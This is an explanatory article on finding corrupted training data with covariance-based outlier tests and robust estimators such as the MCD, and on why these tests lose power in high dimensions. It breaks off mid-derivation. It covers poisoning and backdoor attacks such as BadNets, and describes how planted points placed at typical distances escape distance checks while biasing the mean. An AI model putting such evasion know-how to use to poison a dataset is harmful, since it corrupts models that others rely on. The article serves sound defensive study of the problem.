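# Detecting corrupted training data in high dimensions: covariance-based outlier tests, why they lose power, and the robust estimators that replace them

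## What is corrupted training data, and how can a covariance matrix reveal it?

Training data are the examples from which a statistical or machine-learning model learns. Some may be wrong because a clerk mistyped a number, a sensor failed, two records were merged, or someone planted examples to change what the model learns. Robust statistics, a field dating from the 1960s, studies how to find such points and how to compute sound estimates while some of them remain in the data. Points from the clean distribution are called inliers, and all others are called outliers, whether they come from errors or attacks. The contamination fraction, ε, is the share of outliers in the dataset.

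A height of 1,820 cm is an easy outlier to find. A point whose values all look normal is harder. Here are nine invented people:

| Person | Height (cm) | Weight (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 184 | 82 |
| B | 156 | 58 |
| C | 178 | 84 |
| D | 162 | 56 |
| E | 179 | 71 |
| F | 161 | 69 |
| G | 173 | 67 |
| H | 167 | 73 |
| I | 182 | 58 |

Checking height or weight alone would not flag Person I, who is neither the tallest nor the lightest. But the other tall people weigh at least 71 kg, and the other light people are at most 162 cm tall. Survey researchers screen for the same problem. *Relations between sleep quality and academic performance among Vietnamese high-school students* (2026) notes that a respondent can be in the normal range on every variable and still not fit the relationship between the variables.

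### Mean, covariance and Mahalanobis distance

The covariance matrix describes that pattern. Take persons A to H first. Their mean is 170 cm and 70 kg. The variance of a variable is its average squared deviation from the mean (by convention the sum is divided by n − 1, where n is the number of points). The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations, and it is positive when the two tend to rise together. With d variables these numbers fill a d × d table, the covariance matrix Σ. For A to H it is:

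| | Height | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 100 | 80 |
| Weight | 80 | 100 |

Adding person I raises the variance of height from 100 to 103.5 and the variance of weight by the same amount, but it lowers the covariance between height and weight from 80 to 54.

The change is clearer along the matrix's eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions along which the data's coordinates are uncorrelated. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the variance in its direction. For A to H, the top eigenvector points toward "taller and heavier" and has eigenvalue 180, while the other points toward "taller and lighter" and has eigenvalue 20. Adding person I raises the smaller eigenvalue from 20 to 49.5, so one record in nine more than doubles the variance in the direction where the clean data vary least.

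Mahalanobis distance turns this into a score for a single point. It measures how far a point x lies from the mean μ, in units of the data's own spread in each direction:

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

With two variables the formula can be worked by hand. Person I deviates from the mean of A to H by +12 cm and −12 kg, and the determinant of Σ is 100·100 − 80·80 = 3,600. So

D² = [100·12² − 2·80·12·(−12) + 100·(−12)²] / 3,600 = 51,840 / 3,600 = 14.4,

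and D is about 3.8. Someone 182 cm tall who weighed 82 kg would be just as far from the mean on a ruler, at +12 and +12. The middle term would then change sign, and D² would be only 1.6. The same result follows from the eigenvalues: person I lies 17 units out in a direction where the standard deviation is √20, or 4.5, and 17 / 4.5 is again 3.8.

### The cutoff, false positives and power

If the clean data are Gaussian and the analyst knows their true mean and covariance, then D² for a clean point follows the chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of d squared independent standard normal variables. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) uses the customary cutoff, which treats a point as suspicious if its D² exceeds the value that 97.5% of clean points stay below. For two variables, that value is 7.38. Person I is well above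 it, and a clean person would lie as far out as Person I only about once in 1,340 cases.

Eight people are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix reliably, so the calculation treats the figures above as the true values for clean data. Analysts seldom know those values in practice. If they compute the mean and covariance from all nine records, person I's D² falls to 4.6, below the cutoff, because the outlier inflates the covariance used to measure its distance. Statisticians call this masking.

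The false-positive rate is the probability that a test flags a clean point. At the 97.5% cutoff this is 2.5%, so the test flags about 250 points in a clean dataset of 10,000. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) retells the statistician John Tukey's story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud to find 11 significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 12.5 expected by chance alone.

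Power is the probability that a test flags a corrupted point or dataset, and it depends on what the corruption looks like. If outliers scatter around person I's position with the same covariance as the clean data, the 7.38 cutoff catches about 89% of them. If their center is only half as far from the mean, it catches about 28%. Raising the cutoff to 13.8 would cut false positives to one in a thousand, but power against the farther group would fall from 89% to about 58%. Judging a test therefore requires knowing its power as well as its false-positive rate, and which outliers that power applies to.

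### Errors, sabotage and backdoors

Accidental errors are the oldest kind of corruption. In an example from Rousseeuw and Hubert, someone records one of five length measurements as 63.1 instead of 6.31, which raises the average from 6.29 to 17.65. Because such errors aren't designed to escape notice, they often lie far from the rest of the data.

Attackers choose where to place the data points they add. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on training data, called poisoning, by the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning makes the whole model perform worse. In one early demonstration, researchers added spam full of words from legitimate mail to a filter's training data, and the filter began to reject legitimate messages. Such attacks usually show up in a model's ordinary accuracy figures, but only after they have made the model worse.

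A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when an input carries a chosen trigger. In BadNets, the first published backdoor attack, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Because the model errs only on triggered inputs, its accuracy on ordinary inputs does little to reveal the backdoor, so the defender has more reason to inspect the training data. NIST also lists targeted attacks that need no trigger and change the prediction on a few selected inputs. According to NIST, cleaning the training data works better against backdoors when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, and worse against stealthy attacks.

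### What the adversary may do

To prove anything about a test, one has to fix what the corruption can and cannot do. The classical model is Peter Huber's, from 1964. Every data point comes independently from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the clean distribution and Q is any distribution at all. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses it as the basic model of poisoned training data, for sabotage and backdoors alike. An adversary in Huber's model may know P and the algorithm, and may choose the worst possible Q. What it cannot do is look at the clean sample or delete anything from it. The number of outliers is also left to chance. As *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes, the model fixes only the average: with ε = 5% and 1,000 points one expects 50 outliers, give or take seven or so.

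The strong contamination model gives the adversary much more power. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines it as a process in which n clean points are drawn, and the adversary then inspects them, removes up to εn of its choice, and replaces those with arbitrary points. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) singles out two added powers, seeing the sample and removing points from it. Removal alone can bias an estimate. An adversary who deletes the tallest 10% of people from a large Gaussian sample lowers the mean height by about a fifth of a standard deviation without adding any false records. Checking the remaining records one by one would not reveal the corruption, because each of them is genuine.

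In oblivious models, which lie between these two, the adversary commits to its corruption before anyone draws the sample. In one common version, it can replace P with any distribution within total variation distance ε of P, meaning that the probability of any event changes by at most ε.

Seeing the data hardly helps the adversary when the task is to estimate a mean. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) notes that the required sample size is of the same order either way. But when the task is to decide whether the clean mean is zero or at least some distance from it, the paper shows that an adversary who sees the sample can force the tester to collect more data, at least if the tester has unlimited computing time. For tests that run in reasonable time, the paper's evidence suggests that this difference in sample size disappears.

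Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that any algorithm that withstands an oblivious adversary will also withstand the corresponding adversary that reads the sample, provided that the algorithm collects a larger sample and runs on a random subset of it. They therefore recommend subsampling to practitioners. The guarantee requires much more data, though, since the larger sample in their bound grows with the fourth power of the original size.

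Deciding which model fits a real case takes judgement. Typing errors closely resemble Huber's mixture, as does poisoned data that a stranger posts on public web pages without knowing what else the dataset will contain. An insider who can edit the finished dataset is much closer to the strong adversary.

### Three different aims

One aim is to flag individual bad points, as the Mahalanobis cutoff does. Flagged points still need checking, because, as Rousseeuw and Hubert warn, a point far from the majority may be correct but unusual. *The utility of multivariate outlier detection techniques for data quality evaluation* (2019) describes how ONDRI, a large Canadian study of neurodegenerative disease, did this checking. Staff listed the participants flagged by at least two of four multivariate methods and sent the list to the teams responsible for the data. Those teams checked each record, classed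 it as either erroneous or atypical but correct, and fixed only the errors.

Detecting that a dataset is corrupted is sometimes easier than identifying the corrupted points. Suppose the 97.5% cutoff flags 320 points out of 10,000. If the data were clean and Gaussian, we would expect 250, with a standard deviation of about 16. The excess of 70 is more than four standard deviations, so either the data are corrupted or the clean data have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Even if the data are corrupted, roughly three in four of the flagged points are probably clean.

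Donoho and Jin worked out how small a shift can be detected in a single variable when a small fraction of the observations has shifted upward by a common amount. For a million observations of which about 250 have shifted, their formula gives a limit near 1.7 standard deviations. Some 48,000 clean observations exceed that value by chance, so the 250 shifted ones cannot be identified. The formula describes the limit of very large samples, so the figure is only a guide.

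The covariance matrix is another way to check the whole dataset. *Robust covariance estimation and Mahalanobis distances relevance*, a worked example from the Python library scikit-learn, replaces 25 of 125 points with others that spread widely in the second variable. The variance of that variable should be 1, but it is 7.5 when computed from the full dataset. Anyone who knows what clean data look like can tell from this difference that the dataset is corrupted.

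The remaining aim is to estimate the clean mean or covariance despite the corruption, but some error is unavoidable. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls Huber's model quite pessimistic because no estimator converges to the truth while ε stays fixed, however much data arrives. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why using two Gaussians with the same spread whose means differ by an amount proportional to ε. An adversary can choose a different Q for each Gaussian so that the two mixtures are identical. An analyst then can't determine which mean is correct, even with infinite data.

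The estimator does not need to find every outlier. Diakonikolas and Kane observe that outliers at moderate distances in random directions largely cancel out in the average, while the harmful ones shift it in the same direction. Which outliers do harm also depends on the quantity being estimated. Person I changes the group's mean height by only 1.3 cm but cuts the covariance of height and weight by a third.

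## How do the classical robust estimators find outliers in a few dimensions?

Person I's record reduced its own Mahalanobis distance by inflating the covariance matrix. A group of similar outliers does this far more effectively. Suppose a dataset holds 100 records. Eighty are clean, with the same mean and covariance as persons A to H, and a faulty import has added 20 copies of person I's values, 182 cm and 58 kg. Against the clean mean and covariance, each copy has a D² of 14.4, well above the cutoff of 7.38. If an analyst estimates the mean and covariance from all 100 records, the mean becomes 172.4 cm and 67.6 kg, and the variance in the "taller and lighter" direction rises from 20 to 62. Each copy's D² then falls to 3.0, below the cutoff.

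More extreme values would hardly change this. If the copies lay twice as far out, at 194 cm and 46 kg, their D² would be 3.7. In general, if a share ε of the records sits at one spot whose true squared distance is D², the contaminated mean and covariance give it a squared distance of

(1 − ε)D² / (1 + εD²),

which always stays below (1 − ε)/ε. For ε = 20% that ceiling is 4. With two variables, a tight cluster that makes up more than about 12% of the data stays under the 7.38 cutoff however wild its values are.

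The same thing happens with one variable. In the length measurements where someone typed 63.1 for 6.31, Rousseeuw and Hubert find that the wrong value lies only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, short of the usual cutoff of 2.5. With five measurements, no value can lie more than 4/√5 ≈ 1.79 standard deviations from the mean. If the analyst replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with a rescaled median of the absolute deviations, the wrong value's score rises from 1.79 to 1,277.5.

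The 20 copies also cause the opposite error, swamping, in which outliers distort the estimates so that clean points look suspicious. The copies add no spread in the "taller and heavier" direction, so the variance there falls from 180 to 144. A genuine person of 195 cm and 95 kg has a true D² of 6.9, but the contaminated estimates raise it to 8.9, so the test would flag that person and pass all 20 false records.

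Scattered outliers mask one another much less. scikit-learn's *Robust vs Empirical covariance estimate* simulates 80 points with five variables and shifts each outlier by five standard deviations in every variable, up or down at random. These shifts roughly cancel in the mean and inflate the variance equally in all directions. With those settings, the typical outlier drops below the 97.5% cutoff only when outliers make up about 37% of the data, whereas in a tight cluster it would do so at about 7%.

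### The smallest ellipsoid and the smallest determinant

The classical robust estimators fit the bulk of the data first, then measure each point's distance from that fit. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008), in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, argue that robust estimation and outlier detection are essentially the same problem, since solving either one solves the other. They start with estimation because it is easier to find enough good points than to find all the bad ones.

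Rousseeuw introduced two estimators of this kind in the mid-1980s. Both use h of the n points, where the analyst chooses h between half the data and all of it. The minimum volume ellipsoid (MVE) is the smallest ellipsoid that contains h points. Its center estimates the mean, and its shape, after rescaling, estimates the covariance matrix. *Minimum volume ellipsoid* (Van Aelst and Rousseeuw, 2009) applies it to 62 samples of pulp fiber with four measurements each. Classical distances suggest at most two mild outliers, while MVE distances show two extreme outliers and seven less extreme ones.

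The MVE is inefficient on clean data. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as many points, compared with four times for an ordinary mean. But Van Aelst and Rousseeuw note that the largest bias a given share of outliers can cause in the MVE is generally low and compares well with the MCD's.

The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator uses the h points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and its square root is proportional to the volume of the ellipsoid that the matrix describes, so a small determinant means a compact set of points. For the nine people in the first table, with h = 8, leaving out person I gives the smallest determinant, 3,600, and leaving out person B gives the next smallest, about 6,800. The MCD therefore uses persons A to H, and person I's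 D² returns to 14.4, before the corrections described below.

### The FAST-MCD algorithm

With nine people one can try every subset. With 677 points and h at 75% of them, the number of subsets has more than 160 digits. Rousseeuw and Van Driessen published a practical approximation, FAST-MCD, in 1999. Hubert and colleagues set it out in their 2008 review:

1. Draw d + 1 points at random and compute their mean and covariance matrix. If the determinant is zero, add points until it is not.
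2. Compute the distance of all n points from that mean, using that covariance, and keep the h closest.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of those h points, recompute all n distances, and again keep the h closest. This is a concentration step, or C-step. Do it twice.
4. Repeat from many random starts. Keep the ten subsets with the lowest determinants and apply C-steps to each until its determinant stops falling.
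5. Choose the subset with the lowest determinant of all.

The starting sets are small because a small set is more likely to contain no outliers. If 20% of the points are outliers and d = 9, a random set of ten points is clean about 11% of the time, and 50 such sets have a 99.7% chance of including at least one clean one. A random set of several hundred points would almost never be clean.

C-steps work because they can never raise the determinant. Let m₁ and S₁ be the mean and covariance of the current h points, and m₂ and S₂ those of the next h points, dividing by h in both cases. Measured with m₁ and S₁, the squared distances of the current points average exactly d. The next subset consists of the h points with the smallest distances, so its average is at most d. That average equals

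trace(S₁⁻¹S₂) + (m₂ − m₁)ᵀS₁⁻¹(m₂ − m₁),

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues. The second term can't be negative, so the trace is at most d, and the d eigenvalues of S₁⁻¹S₂ average at most 1. Non-negative numbers that average at most 1 have a product of at most 1, and here the product is det S₂ / det S₁.

The argument only requires that the sum of the distances not increase. Boudt, Rousseeuw and colleagues (2018) state the theorem with this condition for a modified MCD in *The Minimum Regularized Covariance Determinant estimator*. The original proof instead used a uniqueness property that Grübel published in 1988, according to *A Stability Framework for Parameter Selection in the Minimum Covariance Determinant Problem* (2024).

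There are finitely many subsets, so the determinant stops falling after a finite number of steps. C-steps may stop at a subset they can't improve even though a better one exists, so the algorithm uses many starts. Even with many starts, it isn't guaranteed to find the true minimum.

### Correcting the scale and recovering lost precision

Even in clean data, the chosen h points leave out the edges of the cloud, so their covariance is too small. FAST-MCD multiplies it by a consistency factor, which makes the estimate correct for large Gaussian samples. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) gives the formula for this factor. For two variables, the factor is about 1.86 when h is 75% of the data and about 3.26 when h is half. A further factor corrects for small samples.

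Discarding so many points also costs precision. Statisticians measure this by efficiency: an estimator with 50% efficiency needs twice as much clean data as the sample covariance to be equally precise. To recover some of the loss, the algorithm ends with a reweighting step. It computes every point's distance from the raw MCD fit, drops the points beyond the 97.5% chi-square cutoff, and recomputes the mean and covariance from all the rest. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw list these efficiencies for the variances on the diagonal of the matrix:

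| Estimator | 2 variables | 10 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Raw MCD, h = half the data | 6% | 20.5% |
| Raw MCD, h = 75% of the data | 26.2% | 45.9% |
| Reweighted MCD, h = half the data | 45.5% | 82% |

With two variables and h set to half the data, the raw MCD needs roughly 17 times as much clean data as the sample covariance to be as accurate, and the reweighted version needs a little over twice as much.

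### Breakdown point and affine equivariance

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of corrupted points that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. For the mean it is 1/n, because a single corrupted point can move the mean any distance. A covariance estimate breaks down if its largest eigenvalue can grow without limit or its smallest can shrink to zero. In the second case the matrix cannot be inverted, so Mahalanobis distances cannot be computed.

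If no more than d of the clean points lie on any one hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), the raw MCD has a breakdown point of

min(n − h + 1, h − d) / n.

The first term applies because, with n − h + 1 outliers, every subset of h points must include at least one. The second applies because an adversary who controls h − d points can place them on a hyperplane through d clean ones. The covariance matrix of those h points then has a determinant of zero, so the MCD will choose them. Reweighting does not lower the breakdown point, which for 677 points and nine variables is 49% at h = 343, the setting that tolerates the most outliers, and 25% when h is 75% of the data.

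The breakdown point measures only how much contamination can make the error unlimited. An estimate can still be badly off with less contamination, so Van Aelst and Rousseeuw also ask for low bias.

The MVE and the MCD are also affine equivariant, which means that if the variables are shifted, rescaled, rotated or linearly mixed, the estimates change in the same way. Converting centimeters to inches, or replacing height and weight with their sum and difference, leaves every robust distance unchanged. For the MCD, this is because a linear change of coordinates multiplies the determinant of every subset's covariance by the same number, so the same subset still has the smallest determinant. No affine equivariant estimator can have a breakdown point above 50%.

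### Classical and MCD distances on the same data

When Philips started a new production line for metal television parts, engineers took nine measurements on each of 677 parts. In the 2008 review, Hubert and colleagues show that the classical distances find only a few isolated outliers, while the MCD distances reveal a strongly deviating group from part 491 to part 565 and a change in the process after the first 100 parts. The engineers investigated and explained both. The group makes up 11% of the data, so by the formula at the start of this section, its center could not have a classical D² above 8.0 no matter how far the parts deviated, which is below the cutoff of 19.0 for nine variables.

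Masking also distorts what an analyst concludes about the clean data. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw look at malic acid and proline, an amino acid, in 59 Italian wines. Classical distances show three mild outliers, while MCD distances show eight. The outliers alone account for an apparent correlation of −0.37 between the two substances, which the MCD estimates at 0.10.

MCD distances can also reveal a second population of valid records. In a sky survey of 132,402 objects, from which astronomers had already removed physically impossible measurements, classical distances on six variables looked as expected for a single Gaussian distribution. The MCD distances split the objects into two groups, which the astronomers identified as mainly stars and mainly galaxies.

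### How many points to keep, and how many to collect

A smaller h tolerates more outliers but gives a less precise estimate. Hubert and colleagues typically set h to 75% of the data, which tolerates up to 25% outliers. If 30% of the points are outliers, a subset of that size must contain some of them.

Li and Jin (2026), in *Initial Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation*, propose choosing h from the data. For each candidate h, they fit the chosen subset and record the distance of the nearest point left out. This distance tends to grow as the subset takes in more clean points. When a group of outliers starts to enter, the covariance expands and the distance falls. They pick the first h at which the distance peaks, comparing each h with others that differ from it by up to 8% of the sample size.

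They tested the rule in 1,000 simulations per setting, using a fast approximation that ranks points by how central they are. The rule kept 87% to 90% of the points on average with 10% contamination and about 70% with 30% contamination, close to the true share of clean points in both cases. In the main comparison, however, the outliers lay more than 25 standard deviations from the center. A group that overlaps the clean data would produce a much less distinct peak.

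A covariance matrix computed from d or fewer points always has a determinant of zero, so the MCD needs h to exceed d. Since h can be as small as half the data, n must exceed 2d. The usual rule of thumb is stricter, at n > 5d. Boudt and colleagues trace it to a 1990 paper by Rousseeuw and Van Zomeren.

The margin is needed because of noise. At n = 5d, a subset of half the data has only 2.5 points per variable, and the search tends to pick subsets that happen to have little spread in some direction. The estimated variance in that direction is then too small, so clean points look too far away. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw warn that the chi-square cutoff often flags too many points when applied to MCD distances, and recommend a cutoff from an F-distribution for small samples. Their own analysis of all 13 measurements on the 59 wines has 4.5 wines per variable, just short of the rule. In that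 analysis, the MCD exposed seven clear outliers that classical distances missed. For more than about 20 variables, Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend other methods, such as a regularised MCD.

### Which outliers defeat which method

In *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection*, Guillot, Godichon-Baggioni and colleagues (2026) compare the MCD with several alternatives, including their own method for data that arrive one point at a time. That method replaces the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, and estimates the covariance from a similar median of matrices. Each new point moves the estimates by a step whose length does not depend on how far away the point is, so an extreme point has little more influence than an ordinary one. One version updates after every point and another after every ten.

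The comparison also includes the ordinary sample covariance and the orthogonalised Gnanadesikan–Kettenring estimator (OGK). OGK builds a covariance matrix from robust estimates for each pair of variables, then corrects it using its eigenvectors.

In the simulations, clean points come from a Gaussian with correlated variables, and outliers come from a Gaussian that differs from it in one respect. Guillot and colleagues raised the contamination fraction in steps, keeping the earlier outliers in place each time. They tested four kinds of outlier:

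- wider spread, with standard deviations 2, 10 or 100 times those of the clean data;
- a shifted center, moved by 5, 10 or 50 units in every variable, with alternating signs;
- narrower spread around the same center, at 0.5, 0.1 or 0.01 times the clean standard deviations;
- the same center and variances, but stronger correlations between variables.

Widely spread outliers badly distorted the sample covariance, as did shifted outliers even at moderate contamination, while the robust estimates stayed stable in both cases. With widely spread outliers, the MCD estimated the covariance better than the median-based methods, and detection remained effective because the outliers were so far from the rest of the data. With shifted outliers, detection at the largest shift worked up to a contamination fraction of about 35%.

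Narrowly concentrated outliers reversed the ranking. The MCD looks for the most compact set of points, and these outliers are more compact than any clean subset, so it tends to keep them and discard clean points. Its covariance estimate got worse as contamination rose, and so did OGK's. The median-based estimates stayed accurate. The sample covariance's error is also limited here, because moving 30% of the points to the mean shrinks it by 30%.

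None of the methods detected these outliers well. A point drawn with a tenth of the clean spread has, on average, a hundredth of a clean point's D², so it would fall below a distance cutoff even if the analyst knew the true mean and covariance. Results were much the same for the outliers with altered correlations.

The detection results partly reflect a difference in cutoffs. Guillot and colleagues rescaled the distances from their own method so that the median matched the chi-square median, but applied the standard 95% chi-square cutoff to the MCD and OGK distances without rescaling them. For the concentrated outliers, their method produced fewer false alarms than either, though still more than the intended 5%. The errors in the estimated covariance matrix are a fairer comparison because they don't depend on a cutoff.

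The study also used measurements from computer servers, with 38 variables recorded every minute and 23,000 to 28,000 records per sequence. On the three machines it examines in detail, labelled anomalies overlapped heavily with normal records even when the mean and covariance were estimated from clean data alone. The median-based methods soon missed few anomalies, while the MCD and OGK missed markedly more on two of the three machines. Many of the variables were very strongly correlated, which made the determinant very sensitive to the choice of subset and the MCD's results unstable. The study used the labels to calibrate thresholds as well as to score the results, but someone monitoring new servers would not have such labels.

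The median-based methods were also faster, because the MCD and OGK have to be recomputed from scratch whenever new data arrive. Guillot and colleagues know of no online version of the MCD, although *Real-time outlier detection for large datasets by RT-DetMCD* (2019) had already adapted a variant without random starts for real-time use.

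## Why do distance checks lose power as the dimension grows?

The worked examples so far had at most 38 variables, but a neural network that classifies images may compute about 2,000 numbers for each image. Distance checks on such data can fail for two reasons. First, every extra variable adds noise to a point's distance from the mean, which can hide an outlier even when the analyst knows the clean covariance exactly. Second, in practice analysts have to estimate the covariance, and the estimate gets worse as the number of variables approaches the number of points.

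### Noise from the other variables

Suppose the analyst knows the clean data's mean and covariance and uses them to whiten the dataset, so that the variables in the clean data are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. A point's squared Mahalanobis distance D² is then the sum of its squared deviations from the mean across all d variables. For clean Gaussian points, D² has mean d and standard deviation √(2d).

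Now take outliers that scatter in the same way around a center a distance s away. Their D² averages d + s². The shift adds s² whether there are two variables or 10,000, but the noise keeps growing. With s = 5 and a cutoff that flags 5% of clean points, the power falls as follows:

| Variables | Cutoff for D² | Average D² of the outliers | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 27 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 18.3 | 35 | 96% |
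| 100 | 124.3 | 125 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,074.7 | 1,025 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 10,233.8 | 10,025 | 7% |

With 1,000 variables, 95% of clean points lie between 30.2 and 33.0 standard deviations from the mean, and the typical distance is √1,000 ≈ 31.6. The shift of 5 standard deviations is nearly perpendicular to a point's own random deviation, so by Pythagoras it raises the typical distance only to √(1,000 + 5²) ≈ 32.0, well within the range for clean points.

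The test has an even chance of flagging an outlier when s² is about 1.64·√(2d), or when s is about 1.5·d^(1/4). Increasing the number of variables from 100 to 1,600 therefore roughly doubles the shift an outlier needs to have that chance of being flagged, from 4.9 to 9.7.

If an analyst knew the direction of the shift, they could measure each point along that direction alone and ignore the noise in all the others. The power for s = 5 would then be 99.96% in any dimension. Without that knowledge, no test can avoid the d^(1/4) growth. *Adaptive estimation of the sparsity in the Gaussian vector model* (2017) puts the smallest squared shift that any test can reliably detect at the order of √d, if the shift may involve many variables and the analyst knows the noise level. If the noise level is unknown and the shift may involve up to a third of the variables, the order rises to d^(3/4). For 1,000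 variables, √d is about 32 and d^(3/4) is about 178.

Knowing something about the shift's direction also helps. *Efficient Robust Constrained Signal Detection via Kolmogorov Width Approximations* (Li and Neykov, 2026) tests for a shift that must lie in a known set, such as an ellipsoid. The method looks for a lower-dimensional subspace that nearly contains the set, and the test runs in reasonable time even against an adversary who sees the sample.

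*ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control* (Archimbaud, Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen, 2016) proves that the average difference between the squared distances of an outlier and a clean point doesn't depend on the dimension d, while the standard deviation of that difference grows like 2√d. In the paper's illustration, 20 of 1,000 points form a shifted cluster, which becomes harder to separate by Mahalanobis distance as the number of variables rises from 6 to 25 to 50, even with robust distances from the MCD. The result implies that the probability of the outlier lying farther out than the clean point falls toward one half, although the paper describes it as falling toward zero. With 1,000 variables and a shift of s = 5 standard deviations, the probability is about 65%.

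### Outliers no farther out than clean points

An adversary doesn't need to place any point outside the shell. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an attack in which every planted point lies at distance √d from the true mean, in the same direction. Each one has a D² of exactly d, the average for clean points. Any cutoff low enough to remove the planted points would remove about half of the clean ones too. If the planted points make up a share ε of the data, they move the mean by

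ε·√d.

With 1,000 variables and ε = 5%, the planted points shift the mean by 1.58 standard deviations, while the sampling error of the mean of 100,000 clean points is about √(d/n) = 0.1. If the adversary instead scattered the 5,000 planted points in random directions at the same distance, they would mostly cancel out and shift the mean by about 0.02.

Identical planted points would stand out as duplicates, but the adversary can easily avoid this by putting half of each point's squared distance into the shared direction and the rest into random scatter. The mean would still move by 1.12.

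The coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each variable separately, can still land far from the true mean in high dimensions because small errors add up across variables. Suppose the shared direction is the one in which all variables rise equally, so that each planted point lies one standard deviation above the mean in every variable. If 5% of the points are planted, each variable's median moves up to the value that 52.6% of clean points fall below, which is 0.066 standard deviations too high. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) gives the general limit on this error as √(π/2)·ε, or about 1.25ε, when the planted fraction ε is small. An error of 0.066 is harmless in one variable, but the same upward error in each of 1,000 variables adds up to a distance of √1,000 × 0.066 ≈ 2.1 standard deviations.

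The geometric median does little better. It is the point where the pulls from all data points balance, with each point pulling at strength 1 whatever its distance. The planted points all pull in one direction, so their combined pull, divided by the total number of data points, is ε. Clean points surround the true mean at distance √d, so moving the estimate by t turns each clean point's pull by an angle of only about t/√d. The clean points therefore balance the planted ones only when t reaches ε√d/(1 − ε), or about 1.7.

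Against this attack, both medians are slightly worse than the ordinary mean, although they still protect against wild values. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) states that, given enough points, an adversary can almost always force an error of order ε√d in the geometric median. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* points out that even unlimited data would not remove this error, and that discarding the points far from the majority and averaging the rest leaves an error of similar size.

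The data contain enough information for a better estimate. Any hyperplane through a point splits the data in two, and the Tukey median is the point for which the smallest share on either side, over all such hyperplanes, is as large as possible. Its error from contamination is of order ε in any dimension, so 5% contamination shifts the estimate by a few hundredths of a standard deviation rather than one or two. But computing it means checking hyperplanes in every direction, and the known exact methods take time that grows exponentially with d. A faster way to find the adversary's direction is to compute the top eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix, since the planted points raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 48.

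### Errors in the estimated covariance

The calculations so far assumed that the analyst knows the clean covariance. A covariance matrix for 1,000 variables has 500,500 separate entries to estimate. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Covariance in High Dimensions* (2025) notes that the sample covariance performs poorly when there are few points per variable, even without outliers.

A law that Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur published in 1967 describes how poorly. Suppose the true covariance is the identity, so that every eigenvalue is 1. When n and d are both large, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance spread over the range from

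(1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))².

For n = 2d, this range runs from 0.086 to 2.91. The data are clean and their true variance is the same in every direction, but the sample variance is 34 times as large in one direction as in another.

Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, which makes the smallest eigenvalues matter most. An eigenvalue of 0.086 multiplies squared distances in its direction by 1/0.086 ≈ 11.7. The table gives the two extreme factors for several sample sizes:

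| Sample size | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Largest factor on D² | Smallest factor on D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2d | 0.086 | 2.91 | 11.7 | 0.34 |
| n = 5d | 0.31 | 2.09 | 3.3 | 0.48 |
| n = 10d | 0.47 | 1.73 | 2.1 | 0.58 |
| n = 100d | 0.81 | 1.21 | 1.2 | 0.83 |

With n = 2d, a shift of 5 can therefore add anything from about 9 to about 290 to the squared distance, depending on its direction, when it should add 25. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) uses the lower end of the eigenvalue range to bound the true variance of a classifier's score. It divides the sample estimate by (1 − √(d/(n − 2)))² minus a small correction.

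The inflated directions outweigh the shrunken ones, so new clean points look too far away. For a clean point that played no part in the estimate, Guillot and colleagues give the exact distribution of the squared distance. It is

((n + 1)/n) · (d(n − 1)/(n − d)) · F(d, n − d),

where F(d, n − d) stands for an F-distributed variable with those degrees of freedom. With 1,000 variables and 2,000 points, the average is 2,004, twice what it should be. The chi-square cutoff of 1,074.7 then flags practically every new clean point. It still flags more than 99% of them with 5,000 points, and with 100,000 points the false-positive rate is about 8% instead of 5%.

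Taking the cutoff from this F-distribution restores the 5% rate but doesn't recover the lost power. For a shift of 5 and 1,000 variables, power falls from 14% when the covariance is known to about 10% when it is estimated from 2,000 points and 7% when it is estimated from 1,100. The loss is small here only because noise from the other variables had already removed most of the power.

### A ceiling on distances within the sample

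People cleaning a training set usually test the same points they used for the estimate. The average squared distance of these points is always (n − 1)d/n, close to the correct value of d, so they don't show the inflation that affects new points. But their distances have an upper limit, as Pires and Branco (2019) prove in *High dimensionality*.

Let Y be the n × d table of deviations from the sample mean, so that the sample covariance is YᵀY/(n − 1). The squared distance of point i is then

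D²ᵢ = (n − 1)·Pᵢᵢ, where P = Y(YᵀY)⁻¹Yᵀ.

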